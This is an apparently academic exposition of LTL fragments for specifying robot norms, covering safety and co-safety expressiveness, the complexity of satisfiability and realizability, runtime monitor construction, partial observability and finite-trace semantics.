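LTL+(F,U) also cannot express some co-safety norms because it lacks X. For example, the duty to deliver within two moves can be written as delivered ∨ X delivered ∨ XX delivered. Repeating the empty entries before a delivery can push it past the deadline, so no formula of LTL+(F,U) expresses this duty. The formula above is in LTL+(G,X), so the duty is a safety norm by Definition 16, even though it requires the robot to achieve something.

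For the same reason, the two fragments are not each other's negations. A trace violates G(p → X q) exactly when it satisfies F(p ∧ X ¬q). This is a co-safety formula, but LTL+(F,U) cannot express it.

### What LTL+(G,X) cannot express

Many rules forbid one event until another has happened. For instance, the warehouse owner may bar the robot from the people-only aisle until a supervisor gives clearance. If the label "clear" marks the step at which the supervisor does so, the norm is (¬aisle) W clear. Like every norm of the form p W q, it is a safety property, but no formula of LTL+(G,X) expresses it.

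To see why, compare two kinds of trace. Fix a large number N and let k be any number from 1 to N.

- Trace A(k) has k empty entries, then "clear", then N empty entries, then "aisle", and empty entries for ever after. It complies with the norm.
- Trace B(k) has k empty entries, then "aisle", and empty entries for ever after. It violates the norm.

For any formula of LTL+(G,X) whose X operators are nested fewer than k deep, if A(k) satisfies the formula, then so does B(k). The proof is again by induction.

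- A condition on a single step has the same truth value on both traces, because both start with an empty entry.
- If the claim holds for φ and for ψ, it also holds for φ ∧ ψ and φ ∨ ψ.
- For X φ, removing the first entry of each trace leaves A(k−1) and B(k−1), and φ has one level of X fewer, so the claim for φ applies.
- For G φ, note that B(k) is the last part of A(k). If φ holds at every step of A(k), it also holds at every step of B(k).

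Any formula has a fixed depth of X operators, so we can choose N larger than that depth and set k = N. If the formula were equivalent to (¬aisle) W clear, A(N) would satisfy it. B(N) would then satisfy it too, even though B(N) violates the norm.

The last step of the induction shows that the fragment has no way to apply a requirement only until clearance is given. A requirement under G applies to a trace and to every later part of it. But a later part may begin after the supervisor has given clearance, and then it can contain an entry into the aisle that would be forbidden at the beginning of a trace. X does not help, because it only reaches a fixed number of steps ahead and the supervisor can take longer than that.

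The proof also shows that U adds expressive power to F and X. A trace violates the clearance norm exactly when it satisfies (¬clear) U (aisle ∧ ¬clear). If this property could be expressed by a formula whose only temporal operators are F and X, with neither inside a negation, then negating that formula and pushing the negation inward would give an LTL+(G,X) formula for the clearance norm, and no such formula exists.

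Some norms containing "until" do belong to the fragment. The warning-light rule, G(light ∨ G closed), is equivalent to light W (G closed). G is enough because the light may go off only once the warehouse has closed permanently, and G closed then stays true at every later step. Similarly, if the "clear" label stayed on for ever once the supervisor had given clearance, the owner could write G(aisle → clear).

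LTL+(G,X) can also express deadlines of a fixed number of steps. The norm G(request → (reply ∨ X reply ∨ XX reply)) requires a reply within two steps of every request. If none comes, the observer can prove the violation two steps after the request. Without the deadline, the norm would be G(request → F reply), which no finite record can prove or refute. Longer deadlines require more X operators. Because these deadlines are counted in steps, a deadline of ten minutes would need a model in which each step takes a known time.

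The following table shows which norms have an equivalent formula in each fragment.

| Norm | LTL+(G,X) | LTL+(F,U) | Standard classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | safety, co-safety |
| X p | yes | no | safety, co-safety |
| G(p → X q) | yes | no | safety |
| G(request → (reply ∨ X reply ∨ XX reply)) | yes | no | safety |
| p W q | no | no | safety |
| F p | no | yes | liveness, co-safety |
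| p U q | no | yes | co-safety |
| F(p ∧ X q) | no | no | liveness, co-safety |
| G F p | no | no | liveness |

If the owner replaces W with U in the clearance norm, so that the supervisor must eventually give clearance, the result is a liveness norm under Definition 16. With W, the norm belongs to neither of the definition's classes. Yet both versions have the same bad prefixes, so an auditor would detect a robot's early entry at the same step under either one.

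### Safety-LTL and extra propositions

The LTL safety properties that LTL+(G,X) cannot express can be written with a richer operator, R. The formula p R q ("p releases q") is true if q holds up to and including the first step at which p holds, or forever if p never holds. Safety-LTL is the set of formulas that use only X and R as temporal operators, with negation applied only to atomic propositions. It contains LTL+(G,X), because G q is the same as "false R q", and it can also express p W q, as q R (p ∨ q). The corresponding fragment for co-safety, coSafety-LTL, uses X and U.

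Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Safety and coSafety Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, recall the theorem that an LTL formula defines a safety property exactly when it is equivalent to some Safety-LTL formula, and a co-safety property exactly when it is equivalent to some coSafety-LTL formula. They credit it to earlier work, including a 1992 paper by Chang, Manna and Pnueli. To show that every Safety-LTL formula defines a safety property, the induction above needs only an added case for R. A trace violates φ R ψ if ψ fails at some step j and φ fails at every step before j, so finitely many bad prefixes are again enough. Defining safety norms with Safety-LTL would therefore have kept the guarantee of finite evidence and also covered the clearance norm.

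The owner could instead keep G and X and add a proposition that serves as memory. Let m mean "no clearance before this step". The clearance norm then becomes

m ∧ G(m → (clear ∨ (¬aisle ∧ X m))).

The label m is true at the start and must stay true, with the robot out of the aisle, until the supervisor gives clearance. A trace over the original labels complies with the clearance norm exactly when one can add m to some of its entries so that this formula holds. The formula is about traces with one more label, so it does not contradict the proof that LTL+(G,X) cannot express the norm. In a transition system, the extra label may require two copies of a state, one for before clearance and one for after.

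*On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (Arteche and Hermo, 2022) uses extra propositions in this way to translate Safety-LTL formulas into the form α ∧ G ψ, where α is a condition on the first step and X is the only temporal operator in ψ. For the norm G(p ∨ G q), for example, it adds a proposition s that is true at the start, stays true while p holds, and becomes false one step after p first fails. From that failure on, q must always hold. A similar trick works for R in general. A proposition r can stand for "p R q holds from here" if ψ requires that whenever r is true, q is true and either p is true now or r is true at the next step.

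Alechina and colleagues single out norms of almost the same form. They call a norm G ψ "state-based" if X is the only temporal operator in ψ, and they show that such norms are comparatively easy to enforce. Adding propositions might therefore extend the benefits of this form to other safety norms, but it would make the system larger.

Arteche and Hermo also report that the norm G(p ∨ G q) cannot be expressed, without extra propositions, in the fragment extended bounded response LTL. That fragment allows R only if the formula on its left refers to a bounded number of future steps. It can express the clearance norm, which LTL+(G,X) cannot, but LTL+(G,X) can express G(p ∨ G q), so neither safety fragment contains the other. Someone choosing between them for norms would have to decide whether rules about order or nested permanent conditions matter more. Rules about order seem much more common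 in practice.

### How hard the fragments are to reason about

Before deploying a norm, its author may want to know whether any trace satisfies it (satisfiability) and whether every trace does, so that it forbids nothing (validity). The author may also ask whether an agent that controls only some of the propositions can guarantee the norm whatever the environment does with the rest (realizability). The difficulty depends on both the question and the fragment. The table gives the results of Artale and colleagues for infinite traces, but where later work disputes an exact result, it gives only a range.

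| Operators, none inside a negation | Satisfiability | Validity | Realizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, X | PSPACE-complete | coNP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| F, X | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| R, X (Safety-LTL) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | between EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME |
| U, X (coSafety-LTL) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | between EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME |

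Every "yes" answer to an NP problem has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, as does every "no" answer to a coNP problem. PSPACE limits only memory, while EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME allow exponential and doubly exponential time. These results concern the worst case, and a typical norm of a few lines may cause no difficulty. They also assume infinite traces, and some formulas change class on finite ones (Geatti, Pessotto and Tonetta, 2025).

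For LTL+(G,X), deciding whether any agent can obey a norm is harder than deciding whether any agent can violate it. A formula with G and X can describe a computation, using G to require that each step follow correctly from the one before. Checking whether a trace satisfies such a formula may require following the computation for exponentially many steps. A violation needs only a few failures at particular steps, so if the norm can be violated at all, some short trace contains those failures.

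#### Some runs or all runs?

The same asymmetry affects a claim in the 2015 paper. Alechina and colleagues state that deciding whether a guard enforces a norm from their fragments is PSPACE-complete, even if the guard is a simple condition on the next state. They derive this from a 2004 paper by Nicolas Markey, citing it for the result that model checking is PSPACE-complete for both LTL+(G,X) and LTL+(U). But "model checking" can mean deciding whether some run of a system satisfies a formula or whether all runs do.

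For LTL+(G,X), the result can only concern whether some run satisfies the norm, unless coNP equals PSPACE, which most researchers doubt. This is because deciding whether all runs satisfy the norm is in coNP. If a run violates the norm, the violation depends on no more steps than the formula has parts. Whenever the run repeats a state between two of these steps, we can cut out the loop and still have a violation. This leaves a bad prefix whose length is at most about the size of the formula times the number of states, and a computer can check it quickly.

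Every run that an enforcing guard allows must comply with the norm, except that under the 2015 paper's definition, any guard enforces a norm that no run of the system satisfies. Detecting this degenerate case requires deciding whether some run satisfies the norm, which is PSPACE-complete. The claim about enforcement is therefore correct for LTL+(G,X), but only because of the degenerate case. A designer who already knows one compliant run of the warehouse, such as the run through the corridor, can rule this case out and has only the coNP problem to solve when checking a guard of this simple kind.

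#### The dispute over realizability

For LTL+(G,X), bad prefixes directly give an algorithm for realizability. Artale and colleagues describe a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes of the formula and is at most exponentially larger than the formula. The agent and its environment then play a game on this automaton, and the agent wins if the automaton never reaches an accepting state. Solving the game takes time proportional to its size, so the whole procedure takes exponential time.

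The exact complexity for Safety-LTL is less clear. In their 2022 paper, Arteche and Hermo argued that it is EXPTIME-complete, because their translation with extra propositions would reduce the problem to the form α ∧ G ψ. The translation works for someone who labels a complete trace afterwards, but it can fail for an agent that has to choose the extra labels as it goes along. Suppose that people in the warehouse control whether the aisle is busy. The formula X busy ∨ X ¬busy is always true, so the robot can guarantee it without doing anything. The translation of "or" adds a proposition c, by which the robot has to say at the first step which of the two sides will hold. The people can then make the other side true. (The proposition m in the clearance norm does not have this problem, because the record so far always determines its correct value.)

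Artale and colleagues noted in 2023 that Arteche and Hermo had acknowledged a flaw, and gave a proof that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. In *Towards the exact complexity of realizability for Safety LTL*, Arteche and Hermo (2024) reported that the earlier proofs of both answers were incorrect, and left the question open. The abstract of Artale and colleagues' March 2025 revision still gives 2EXPTIME-completeness for some of the fragments. The range in the table holds either way. Safety-LTL contains LTL+(G,X), so its realizability problem is at least as hard as that of LTL+(G,X), and the known algorithm for full LTL solves it in doubly exponential time.

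Writing a norm in terms of the past can sometimes avoid the problem. With P for "now or at some earlier step", the clearance norm becomes G(aisle → P clear). Every LTL safety property has such a past form G α, and Artale and colleagues show that realizability for these formulas is EXPTIME-complete. The past form of the clearance norm is as short as the original, but for other norms it may be much longer. Artale and colleagues conjecture that the growth can be exponential, which would cancel the advantage.

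## Detecting a good or bad prefix while the agent runs

Monitoring a running agent is usually much easier than deciding realizability, which is hard because it concerns everything the agent and its environment might do. A monitor has only one record to check. After each step, it reads the new entry and reports a violation, compliance or no verdict yet.

### A monitor built by hand

Suppose the warehouse owner installs an alarm and requires the robot to stand still at the step after any step at which the alarm sounds. The norm is G(alarm → X stop), which belongs to LTL+(G,X). The monitor only has to track whether the alarm sounded at the last step and whether the robot has already violated the norm, so three states are enough. The middle columns of the table give the next state for each possible entry.

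| State | neither | alarm only | stop only | alarm and stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing pending | nothing pending | stop due | nothing pending | stop due | inconclusive |
| stop due | violated | violated | nothing pending | stop due | inconclusive |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated | false |

The monitor starts with nothing pending. Here it reads a record of six steps:

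| Step | Entry | State after reading it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | neither | nothing pending | inconclusive |
| 1 | alarm | stop due | inconclusive |
| 2 | alarm, stop | stop due | inconclusive |
| 3 | stop | nothing pending | inconclusive |
| 4 | alarm | stop due | inconclusive |
| 5 | neither | violated | false |

At step 2 the robot stops, but the alarm is still sounding, so it must also stand still at step 3. At step 5 it violates the norm by moving one step after an alarm. The six entries up to and including step 5 are the shortest bad prefix of the run, and the owner can now switch the monitor off. The norm has no good prefixes, because the alarm can always sound again, so the monitor has no state for compliance. The memory it needs doesn't grow with the length of the run.

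### Building a monitor for any formula

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart show how to construct such a monitor for every LTL formula. The monitor returns "true" on a good prefix, "false" on a bad prefix and "inconclusive" on any other record.

They argue that allowing only the verdicts "true" and "false" would be misleading, and illustrate this with a well-known trap in the programming language C++. A C++ program sets up some of its objects in an undefined order before its main function begins. A thread (a part of the program that runs in parallel) that starts too early may rely on a lock that does not exist yet. The norm (¬spawn) U init, which has the same form as (¬aisle) U delivered, forbids starting a thread before the set-up is complete. The norm is violated if a thread starts too early and satisfied if the set-up finishes first. Until one of these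 happens, both verdicts would be wrong.

For a formula φ, the construction works as follows.

1. Translate φ into a Büchi automaton, and translate ¬φ into another.
2. For each state of each automaton, test whether the automaton would accept at least one infinite trace if it started there. It would if it can reach a loop that contains an accepting state. A graph search finds all such states, which we can call live, in time proportional to the size of the automaton.
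3. As the entries arrive, keep track of the set of states that each automaton could be in.
4. If the automaton for φ cannot be in a live state, no continuation satisfies φ, and the verdict is "false". If the automaton for ¬φ cannot be in a live state, no continuation violates φ, and the verdict is "true". Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive".

The two automata cannot both run out of live states, because every continuation satisfies either φ or ¬φ.

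For the alarm norm, the automaton for φ has the states "nothing pending" and "stop due", and it gets stuck when a due stop does not come. The negation of the norm is F(alarm ∧ X ¬stop). Its automaton starts in a state w. Whenever the alarm sounds, it can stay in w or move to a state g, which represents the case where the robot ignores this alarm. If the robot is moving at the next step, the automaton goes from g to an accepting state v and remains there. Since it can always stay in w, which is live, the verdict "true" never occurs. Tracking both automata produces four combinations of state sets, two of them after a violation. Standard minimisation merges those two, leaving the three states of the hand-built monitor.

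The construction treats the formula as a whole, because the verdicts on its parts do not determine the verdict on the formula. Amjad and colleagues illustrate this with two disjunctions. Before the robot has done anything, F aisle and F ¬aisle are both inconclusive, but F aisle ∨ F ¬aisle is certain to be true. F aisle and F delivered are also inconclusive, and so is their disjunction. No rule for combining two inconclusive verdicts can be right in both cases. Amjad and colleagues show that one can still work from the parts by keeping the whole set of prefixes that prove or refute each part.

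#### How large the monitor can get

A Büchi automaton for a formula of length n may need exponentially many states, and the number of sets of its states may be exponential in that number. The finished monitor therefore has at most 2^(2^O(n)) states. Kupferman and Vardi prove a lower bound of 2^(2^Ω(√n)), so a double exponential is sometimes unavoidable.

The proof uses traces that contain n-bit words and a special marker. The norm requires that if the marker ever appears, the n bits after its first appearance form a word that has not appeared before. If all 2^n possible words have already appeared, the marker completes a bad prefix, because no new word is left. To report the violation at that point, a monitor has to record exactly which words have appeared, and there are 2^(2^n) possible sets of them. The norm's formula has length quadratic in n, which is why the bound contains a square root.

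Bauer and colleagues avoid the second exponential in memory by storing the two automata and updating the sets of possible states at each step, instead of building the finished monitor. The worst case also seems rare. They tested 97 LTL formulas written for real systems, taken from the survey behind the patterns that Spot's documentation classifies. For the 54 formulas that could yield a verdict, the number of states in the monitor was in the same range as the length of the formula.

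### Violations that show in the formula itself

Monitoring software can also rewrite the norm after each entry into what remains to be fulfilled. After an alarm, for example, G(alarm → X stop) becomes stop ∧ G(alarm → X stop). If the robot is moving at the next step, "stop" becomes false, and so does the whole formula. Amjad and colleagues prove that this method never gives a wrong verdict, but it finds every verdict as soon as possible only if the formula simplifier is powerful enough.

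A verdict can come late, as a formula from Kupferman and Vardi shows. In G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), the inner brackets require q to be both true and false at the next step. This is impossible, so the formula is equivalent to G p, and a single step without p is a bad prefix. Rewriting the formula at that step leaves q ∧ ¬q together with the original formula. A simplifier that detects the contradiction reports the violation immediately, but one that only fills in the truth values of propositions has to wait for the next entry, even though every possible entry gives the same result. The formula belongs to LTL+(G,X), so restricting norms to that fragment does not prevent such delays.

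Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix informative if it contains the whole explanation of the violation. To test a record, take the negation of the norm, push all negations inward, and enter the result at the first step as something to be shown. Then follow the operators:

- To show φ ∧ ψ, show both at the same step. To show φ ∨ ψ, choose one of them.
- To show X φ, show φ at the next step.
- To show F φ, show φ now or F φ at the next step.
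- To show G φ, show φ now and G φ at the next step.

There are similar rules for U and R. The record is informative if we can apply the rules so that nothing remains to be shown after its last entry. For example, suppose a record has two steps, with p true at the first and false at the second. For the norm G p, we have to show F ¬p. We postpone it at the first step and show ¬p at the second, so the record is informative. For G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), we have to show F(¬p ∧ (X ¬q ∨ X q)). We can show ¬p at the second step, but we still have to show q or ¬q at a third step, which the record lacks. Adding any third entry makes it informative.

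Kupferman and Vardi use this notion to distinguish three grades of safety formula. The examples in the table are all equivalent to G p, and the last is from Bauer and colleagues.

| Grade | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| intentionally safe | Every bad prefix is informative. | G p |
| accidentally safe | Some bad prefix is not informative, but every violating trace has one that is. | G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)) |
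| pathologically safe | Some violating trace has no informative bad prefix. | G(p ∨ F false) |

In the pathological example, the negation contains G true, which has to be shown again at every step, so the explanation never ends. The grade depends on how the formula is written, not on which runs comply with it. Kupferman and Vardi expect accidentally and pathologically safe formulas to be uncommon, because both contain redundant parts. A less obvious pathological formula is [G(q ∨ F G p) ∧ G(r ∨ F G ¬p)] ∨ G q ∨ G r. If q and r each fail at some step, the bracketed part requires p to end up both permanently true and permanently false, which is impossible, so the whole formula is equivalent to G q ∨ G r.

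They prove that no formula of Safety-LTL, the fragment with X and R, is pathological. The result covers LTL+(G,X), so every violation of a norm in that fragment eventually has an explanation in terms of the norm's own parts. An auditor can test whether a logged record is informative in time proportional to the record's length times the formula's length. A nondeterministic automaton that accepts exactly the informative prefixes is at most exponentially larger than the formula, whereas one for all bad prefixes may be doubly exponentially larger.

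Bauer and colleagues nevertheless prefer monitors that detect every bad prefix, because these report a violation at the earliest possible step. They concede that a user may then find it harder to see why the record is bad. For norms with sanctions, early detection and explanation both matter, since whoever has to pay a fine will want to know which steps broke the rule. A monitor for an LTL+(G,X) norm could report the violation at the first bad prefix and explain it once the record is informative.

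Even the earliest verdict that the labels allow can come too late to be useful. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) point out in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* that by the time a monitor detects a problem, a physical system may already be unable to comply. The warehouse robot on the ramp can no longer avoid the aisle, but a monitor for G ¬aisle still reports "inconclusive".

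#### The shortest possible bad prefix

A monitor finds the shortest bad prefix of the run it reads. The author of a norm may also want to know the shortest bad prefix of any run, because no agent can provably violate the norm in fewer steps. This is the subject of later work by Kupferman and Vardi, in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*. (The co-author here is Gal Vardi, while the paper on informative prefixes is by Kupferman and Moshe Vardi.)

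For a safety formula that some trace violates, the shortest bad prefix is at most exponentially long in the length of the formula, and for some formulas it is that long. A program can find it with polynomial working memory. For formulas that have bad prefixes but are not safety formulas, the shortest one can be doubly exponentially long, and finding it takes exponential memory in the worst case. For norms in LTL+(G,X), the shortest bad prefix is never much longer than the formula, because a violation depends on only a few steps.

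### Norms on which a monitor never reaches a verdict

The response norm G(p → F q) has neither good nor bad prefixes, so the automaton for the norm and the one for its negation always have a live state. After minimisation, the monitor has a single state with the verdict "inconclusive", so its owner would learn nothing about compliance however long it ran.

Bauer and colleagues call a finite record ugly if no finite extension of it is a good or bad prefix. Following Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, so that a verdict always remains possible. For G(p → F q), even the empty record is ugly. For other formulas, a verdict is possible at the start but can become impossible during the run. Under X delivered ∨ G F delivered, the robot has to be at the delivery point at step 1 or else be there infinitely often. If it is there at step 1, the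 monitor reports compliance. Otherwise, compliance depends on G F delivered, which no finite record can settle, so the owner can switch the monitor off.

Every safety property is monitorable. If a record is not already good, some continuation violates the property. This trace begins with a bad prefix, and the longer of this prefix and the record is a bad extension of the record. The same argument, with "good" and "bad" swapped, works for co-safety properties.

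Bauer and colleagues prove that some monitorable properties belong to neither class. One example is the owner's full requirement, G ¬aisle ∧ F delivered, which has no ugly prefixes because a step in the aisle would make any record bad. Yet the monitor outputs "inconclusive" at every step whether the robot waits in the loading bay for ever or delivers through the corridor. A formula can therefore be monitorable even if the monitor never reaches a verdict on some runs.

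Norms that cannot be monitored seem common in practice. In the test by Bauer and colleagues, 43 of the 97 formulas produced a monitor with a single inconclusive state. Spot's count is more favourable, but it includes each pattern only once. The 97 formulas are closer to what people write, and people apparently often leave out the deadline that would make a requirement a safety norm.

### Recognising safety and liveness formulas

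A monitor can detect some violation of a norm exactly when the norm's formula is not a liveness property, which can be checked before the norm is adopted. Deciding whether an LTL formula is a liveness property is EXPSPACE-complete, so it needs exponential memory in the worst case. Deciding whether it is a safety property is only PSPACE-complete.

The literature contains conflicting claims about how much memory is needed to decide whether a formula expresses a liveness property. Exponential memory suffices for the automaton test of Alpern and Schneider, because the automaton is at most exponentially larger than the formula. A 1997 paper claimed that polynomial memory was enough, but Kupferman and Gal Vardi found its proof unconvincing, and other researchers had meanwhile listed the problem as open. Kupferman and Gal Vardi settled it by proving that exponential memory is necessary, and they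 report that Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz independently found another proof.

The proof starts from a tiling problem that is known to need exponential memory. The problem is to decide whether a given set of tiles, with rules about which tiles may be neighbours, can fill a grid with 2^n columns and any number of rows. Kupferman and Gal Vardi construct a formula whose good prefixes describe correct tilings. These are the bad prefixes of the formula's negation, so the negation is a liveness property exactly when no tiling exists.

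The formula has to compare each tile with the one above it, which comes 2^n tiles later in the description. A short formula can do this for one given column but cannot list all 2^n columns, so the constructed formula checks only the column whose number appears at the last marker in the trace. That marker can come after the tiling and give any column's number. Every continuation of a good prefix has to satisfy the formula, so the tiling has to pass the check for every column.

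Both problems are PSPACE-complete if the norm is given as a Büchi automaton, so the difference comes from how concisely LTL can describe large automata. Recognising liveness is easier still in LTL+(G,X), where it is coNP-complete. Since "true" is the only property that is both safety and liveness, a formula of this fragment is a liveness property exactly when it is valid.

### When the observer does not see everything

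So far the monitor has read every label at every step, but real sensors miss some. A speed camera measures a car's speed only while the car is in front of it, and it may not show whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. Bulling and colleagues model this with a function m from runs to sets of runs, which they call a "monitor". If the agent's actual run is r, m(r) contains all the runs that might have taken place as far as the observer can tell.

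The function m applies to complete infinite runs. An ideal monitor, for which m(r) contains only r, could detect that a waiting robot never delivers, which no device that reads finite records can do. To represent a device that has read the record up to step n, we can let m(r) contain every run of the system with the same labels as r up to that step. So m can represent both a monitor's ignorance of the future and its inability to observe some things in the present.

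A monitor detects a violation on r if every run in m(r) violates the norm, and it detects compliance if every run in m(r) complies. If m(r) contains runs of both kinds, the monitor gives no verdict. The monitor is sound for the norm if every violation it detects is real, and complete if it detects every real violation. It is guaranteed to be sound if m(r) always contains r, because if every run in m(r) violates the norm, then r does too. With a noisy camera, m(r) can leave out r, and an innocent agent can be punished as a result. Completeness is harder to achieve because it requires that no violating run look like a compliant one to the monitor.

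Bulling and colleagues illustrate the difference with three states. From q0 the agent can go to q1 or q2, and from either it can return to q0. The proposition p is true at q0 and q1 but not at q2, and the norm is G p, so the agent has to keep going back and forth between q0 and q1. The monitor observes only the agent's first move. If the agent goes to q2, every run that fits the observation violates the norm, and the monitor detects a violation. If the agent instead goes to q1, returns, and always chooses q2 from then on, it also violates the norm. But the observation fits the one compliant run too, so the monitor reaches no verdict, which makes it incomplete, though still sound.

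#### Adding sensors

One remedy is to combine monitors. The combined monitor maps r to the intersection of their sets, because a run remains possible only if no monitor rules it out. Bulling and colleagues give the example of a norm that requires exactly one of two propositions to be true at the next step. A sensor for only one of the propositions can never determine whether a run violates this norm, but the two sensors together always can.

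In a less obvious example, the warehouse owner wants to monitor G ¬aisle but has a sensor only at the delivery point. The owner knows the layout, in which the ramp route takes two more moves than the corridor.

| What the sensor shows | Runs that fit | Verdict on G ¬aisle |
|---|---|---|
| delivery after 2 or 3 moves | corridor | complies |
| delivery after k moves, with k ≥ 4 | corridor after k−2 steps of waiting, or ramp after k−4 | none |
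| no delivery ever | waiting for ever | complies |

Every run through the aisle looks like a run through the corridor with a longer wait, so this monitor never detects a violation. A second sensor in the loading bay would solve the problem. After its last step in the bay, the robot delivers in two moves if it takes the corridor and in four if it takes the ramp. The two sensors together are sound and complete for the norm, although neither observes the aisle.

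#### Changing the norm

Extra sensors can be expensive or impossible to install. In 2014, Alechina, Dastani and Logan proposed keeping the monitor and replacing the norm with an approximation that the monitor can check perfectly and that misses as few violations of the original norm as possible.

A monitor m divides runs into groups, where m(r) is the group of runs it cannot distinguish from r. It can perfectly check only a norm that allows or forbids each group as a whole. Suppose such a norm replaces the original norm N. If the replacement forbade a group containing a run that complies with N, an agent could be sanctioned without having violated N. To avoid this, the replacement may forbid only groups in which every run violates N, and the monitor catches the most violations if the replacement forbids all such groups. The best approximation of N is therefore the set of runs r for which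 m(r) contains at least one run that complies with N.

In the three-state example, this replaces G p with X p. The agent must not go to q2 on its first move but may go there at every later opportunity. The new norm does not let the monitor detect any violation it could not detect before. The designer gets a rule that matches its enforcement, but the agent may now openly do most of what the original norm forbade.

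The approximation is useless to the warehouse owner with a single sensor at the delivery point, because every group with a ramp run also contains a corridor run, so the new norm would forbid nothing. The owner could instead adopt a stricter norm that allows only groups in which every run complies. The robot would then have to deliver within three moves or not at all. A robot that obeys this rule never enters the aisle, and the sensor detects every breach at the moment of delivery. The rule also penalises a robot that harmlessly waits for two or more steps and then uses the corridor. With people in the aisle, this is probably acceptable as long as the robot rarely has a good reason to wait.

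## Norms for tasks that end

No run in the warehouse model has a last step, because the robot stays at the delivery point forever. Many agents, however, work in episodes that end. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (Zhu and De Giacomo, 2022), which states an agent's duties and rights in temporal logic, assumes that an agent spends finitely many steps on a task, though nobody knows in advance how many. The agent ends an episode by choosing a special stop action. Anyone who writes a norm for such an agent has to decide what the norm requires at the last step.

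### Strong and weak next

LTL on finite traces (LTLf) uses the same formulas as LTL but evaluates them on finite traces, usually with at least one step. G p means that p holds at every step of the trace, and F p means that p holds at some step. LTLf has two versions of the "next" operator.

| Formula | True at step i when | At the last step |
|---|---|---|
| X p (strong next) | there is a step i+1, and p is true at it | false |
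| N p (weak next) | p is true at step i+1, if there is such a step | true |

On an infinite trace, X and N are equivalent. On a finite trace, ¬X p is equivalent to N ¬p, so moving the negation inward changes X to N.

The formula N false is true only at the last step, so LTLf can describe how an episode ends. For example, F(delivered ∧ N false) requires the robot to be at the delivery point when it finishes, and no infinite trace satisfies this formula.

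Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* that choosing the wrong operator can make a norm meaningless. No finite trace satisfies G X light, because X light is false at the last step. Every finite trace satisfies F N light, because N light is true at that step.

### Safety on finite traces

The usual definition of safety still works if all continuations are finite. Geatti, Pessotto and Tonetta (2025), in *Safety and Liveness on Finite Words*, call a set of finite traces a safety property if every trace outside it begins with a bad prefix, which no finite continuation can turn into a trace in the set. They prove that this holds exactly when every prefix of a trace in the set is also in the set.

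If the property is a safety property, every prefix of an allowed trace is allowed, because a forbidden prefix would begin with a bad prefix, and so would the whole trace, which would then be forbidden. Conversely, if every prefix of an allowed trace is allowed, a forbidden trace has no allowed continuation. Every forbidden trace is therefore its own bad prefix, so the property is a safety property.

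The standard example of a safety norm, G(p → X q), fails this test. The trace {p} has a single step, at which only p is true. Since there is no next step, X q is false and the trace violates the norm. If a second step is added at which only q is true, the longer trace complies, because q follows the p at the first step and p is false at the second. A violating trace can therefore be extended into a compliant one, so the norm is not a safety property on finite traces.

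Weak next (N) fixes this. The trace {p} satisfies G(p → N q), because N q requires nothing at the last step of a trace. A trace violates the norm only if a step with p is followed by a step without q, and no continuation can undo that. Replacing X with N also works for every other norm in LTL+(G,X), the fragment whose only temporal operators are G and X, neither of them under a negation. A compliant trace stays compliant when its end is cut off, because N and G require nothing of the missing steps.

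For the robot that must stand still after an alarm, the strong version of the norm combines two requirements:

- G(alarm → N stop), which is a safety property.
- The alarm must not be sounding at the last step. This is a liveness property, because one more step without an alarm always satisfies it.

Geatti and colleagues prove that on finite traces, as on infinite ones, every property a finite automaton can recognise splits into a safety part and a liveness part. The split is useful because it distinguishes an agent that ignores an alarm from one that finishes before it has time to respond, and an owner may want to penalise only the first.

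### Systems that may stop at any step

Suppose a designer wants to check that every execution of a system satisfies F p, and the system may stop anywhere. Each prefix of an execution is then an execution too, including the one that consists of the first step alone. If p is false at that step, the check fails, however well the agent behaves later. If p is true there, every execution passes. The check has become a question about the initial state. (If the empty trace also counts as an execution, as it does for Geatti and colleagues, the check always fails.)

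G F p, which means "p infinitely often" on an infinite trace, loses its meaning in a different way. On a finite trace, it holds exactly when p is true at the last step, since F p at that step can only refer to the step itself. If a system may stop at any step, all its executions satisfy G F p only if p is true at every step, which is the same condition as G p.

Both results follow from a general theorem by Geatti and colleagues. In such a system, checking a formula on all executions amounts to checking it on every prefix of every execution. The duty to answer requests, G(request → F reply), therefore becomes G(request → reply), which requires a reply at the same step as the request.

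A designer can avoid this by marking the states in which an episode may end. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines terminating systems in this way and counts a path as an execution only if it ends in a marked state. If the delivery point is the only marked state in the warehouse, F delivered is no longer tested on unfinished journeys, but it holds trivially because every execution ends with a delivery. The robot that waits in the loading bay forever never completes an execution, so the check does not cover it. A step limit would fix this, provided that reaching it also counts as an end.

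Bansal and colleagues compare terminating systems with systems that run forever, where an infinite run satisfies an LTLf formula if at least one of its prefixes does. Checking a system against a formula is PSPACE-complete if the system terminates and EXPSPACE-complete if it doesn't. In a terminating system, a counterexample is a finite execution that violates the formula. In a non-terminating system, it is an infinite run on which every prefix violates the formula, and an automaton that recognises such runs may need doubly exponentially many states. They therefore recommend that tools for generating strategies from LTLf formulas produce terminating strategies.

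### A demand on every prefix

Requiring a formula to hold on every prefix causes problems for F p but can be useful for prohibitions. Zhu and De Giacomo say that a trace, finite or infinite, satisfies an LTLf formula φ "on all prefixes" if each of its non-empty finite prefixes satisfies φ. This always gives a safety property, because if a trace fails, one of its prefixes violates φ, and every continuation of that prefix fails too.

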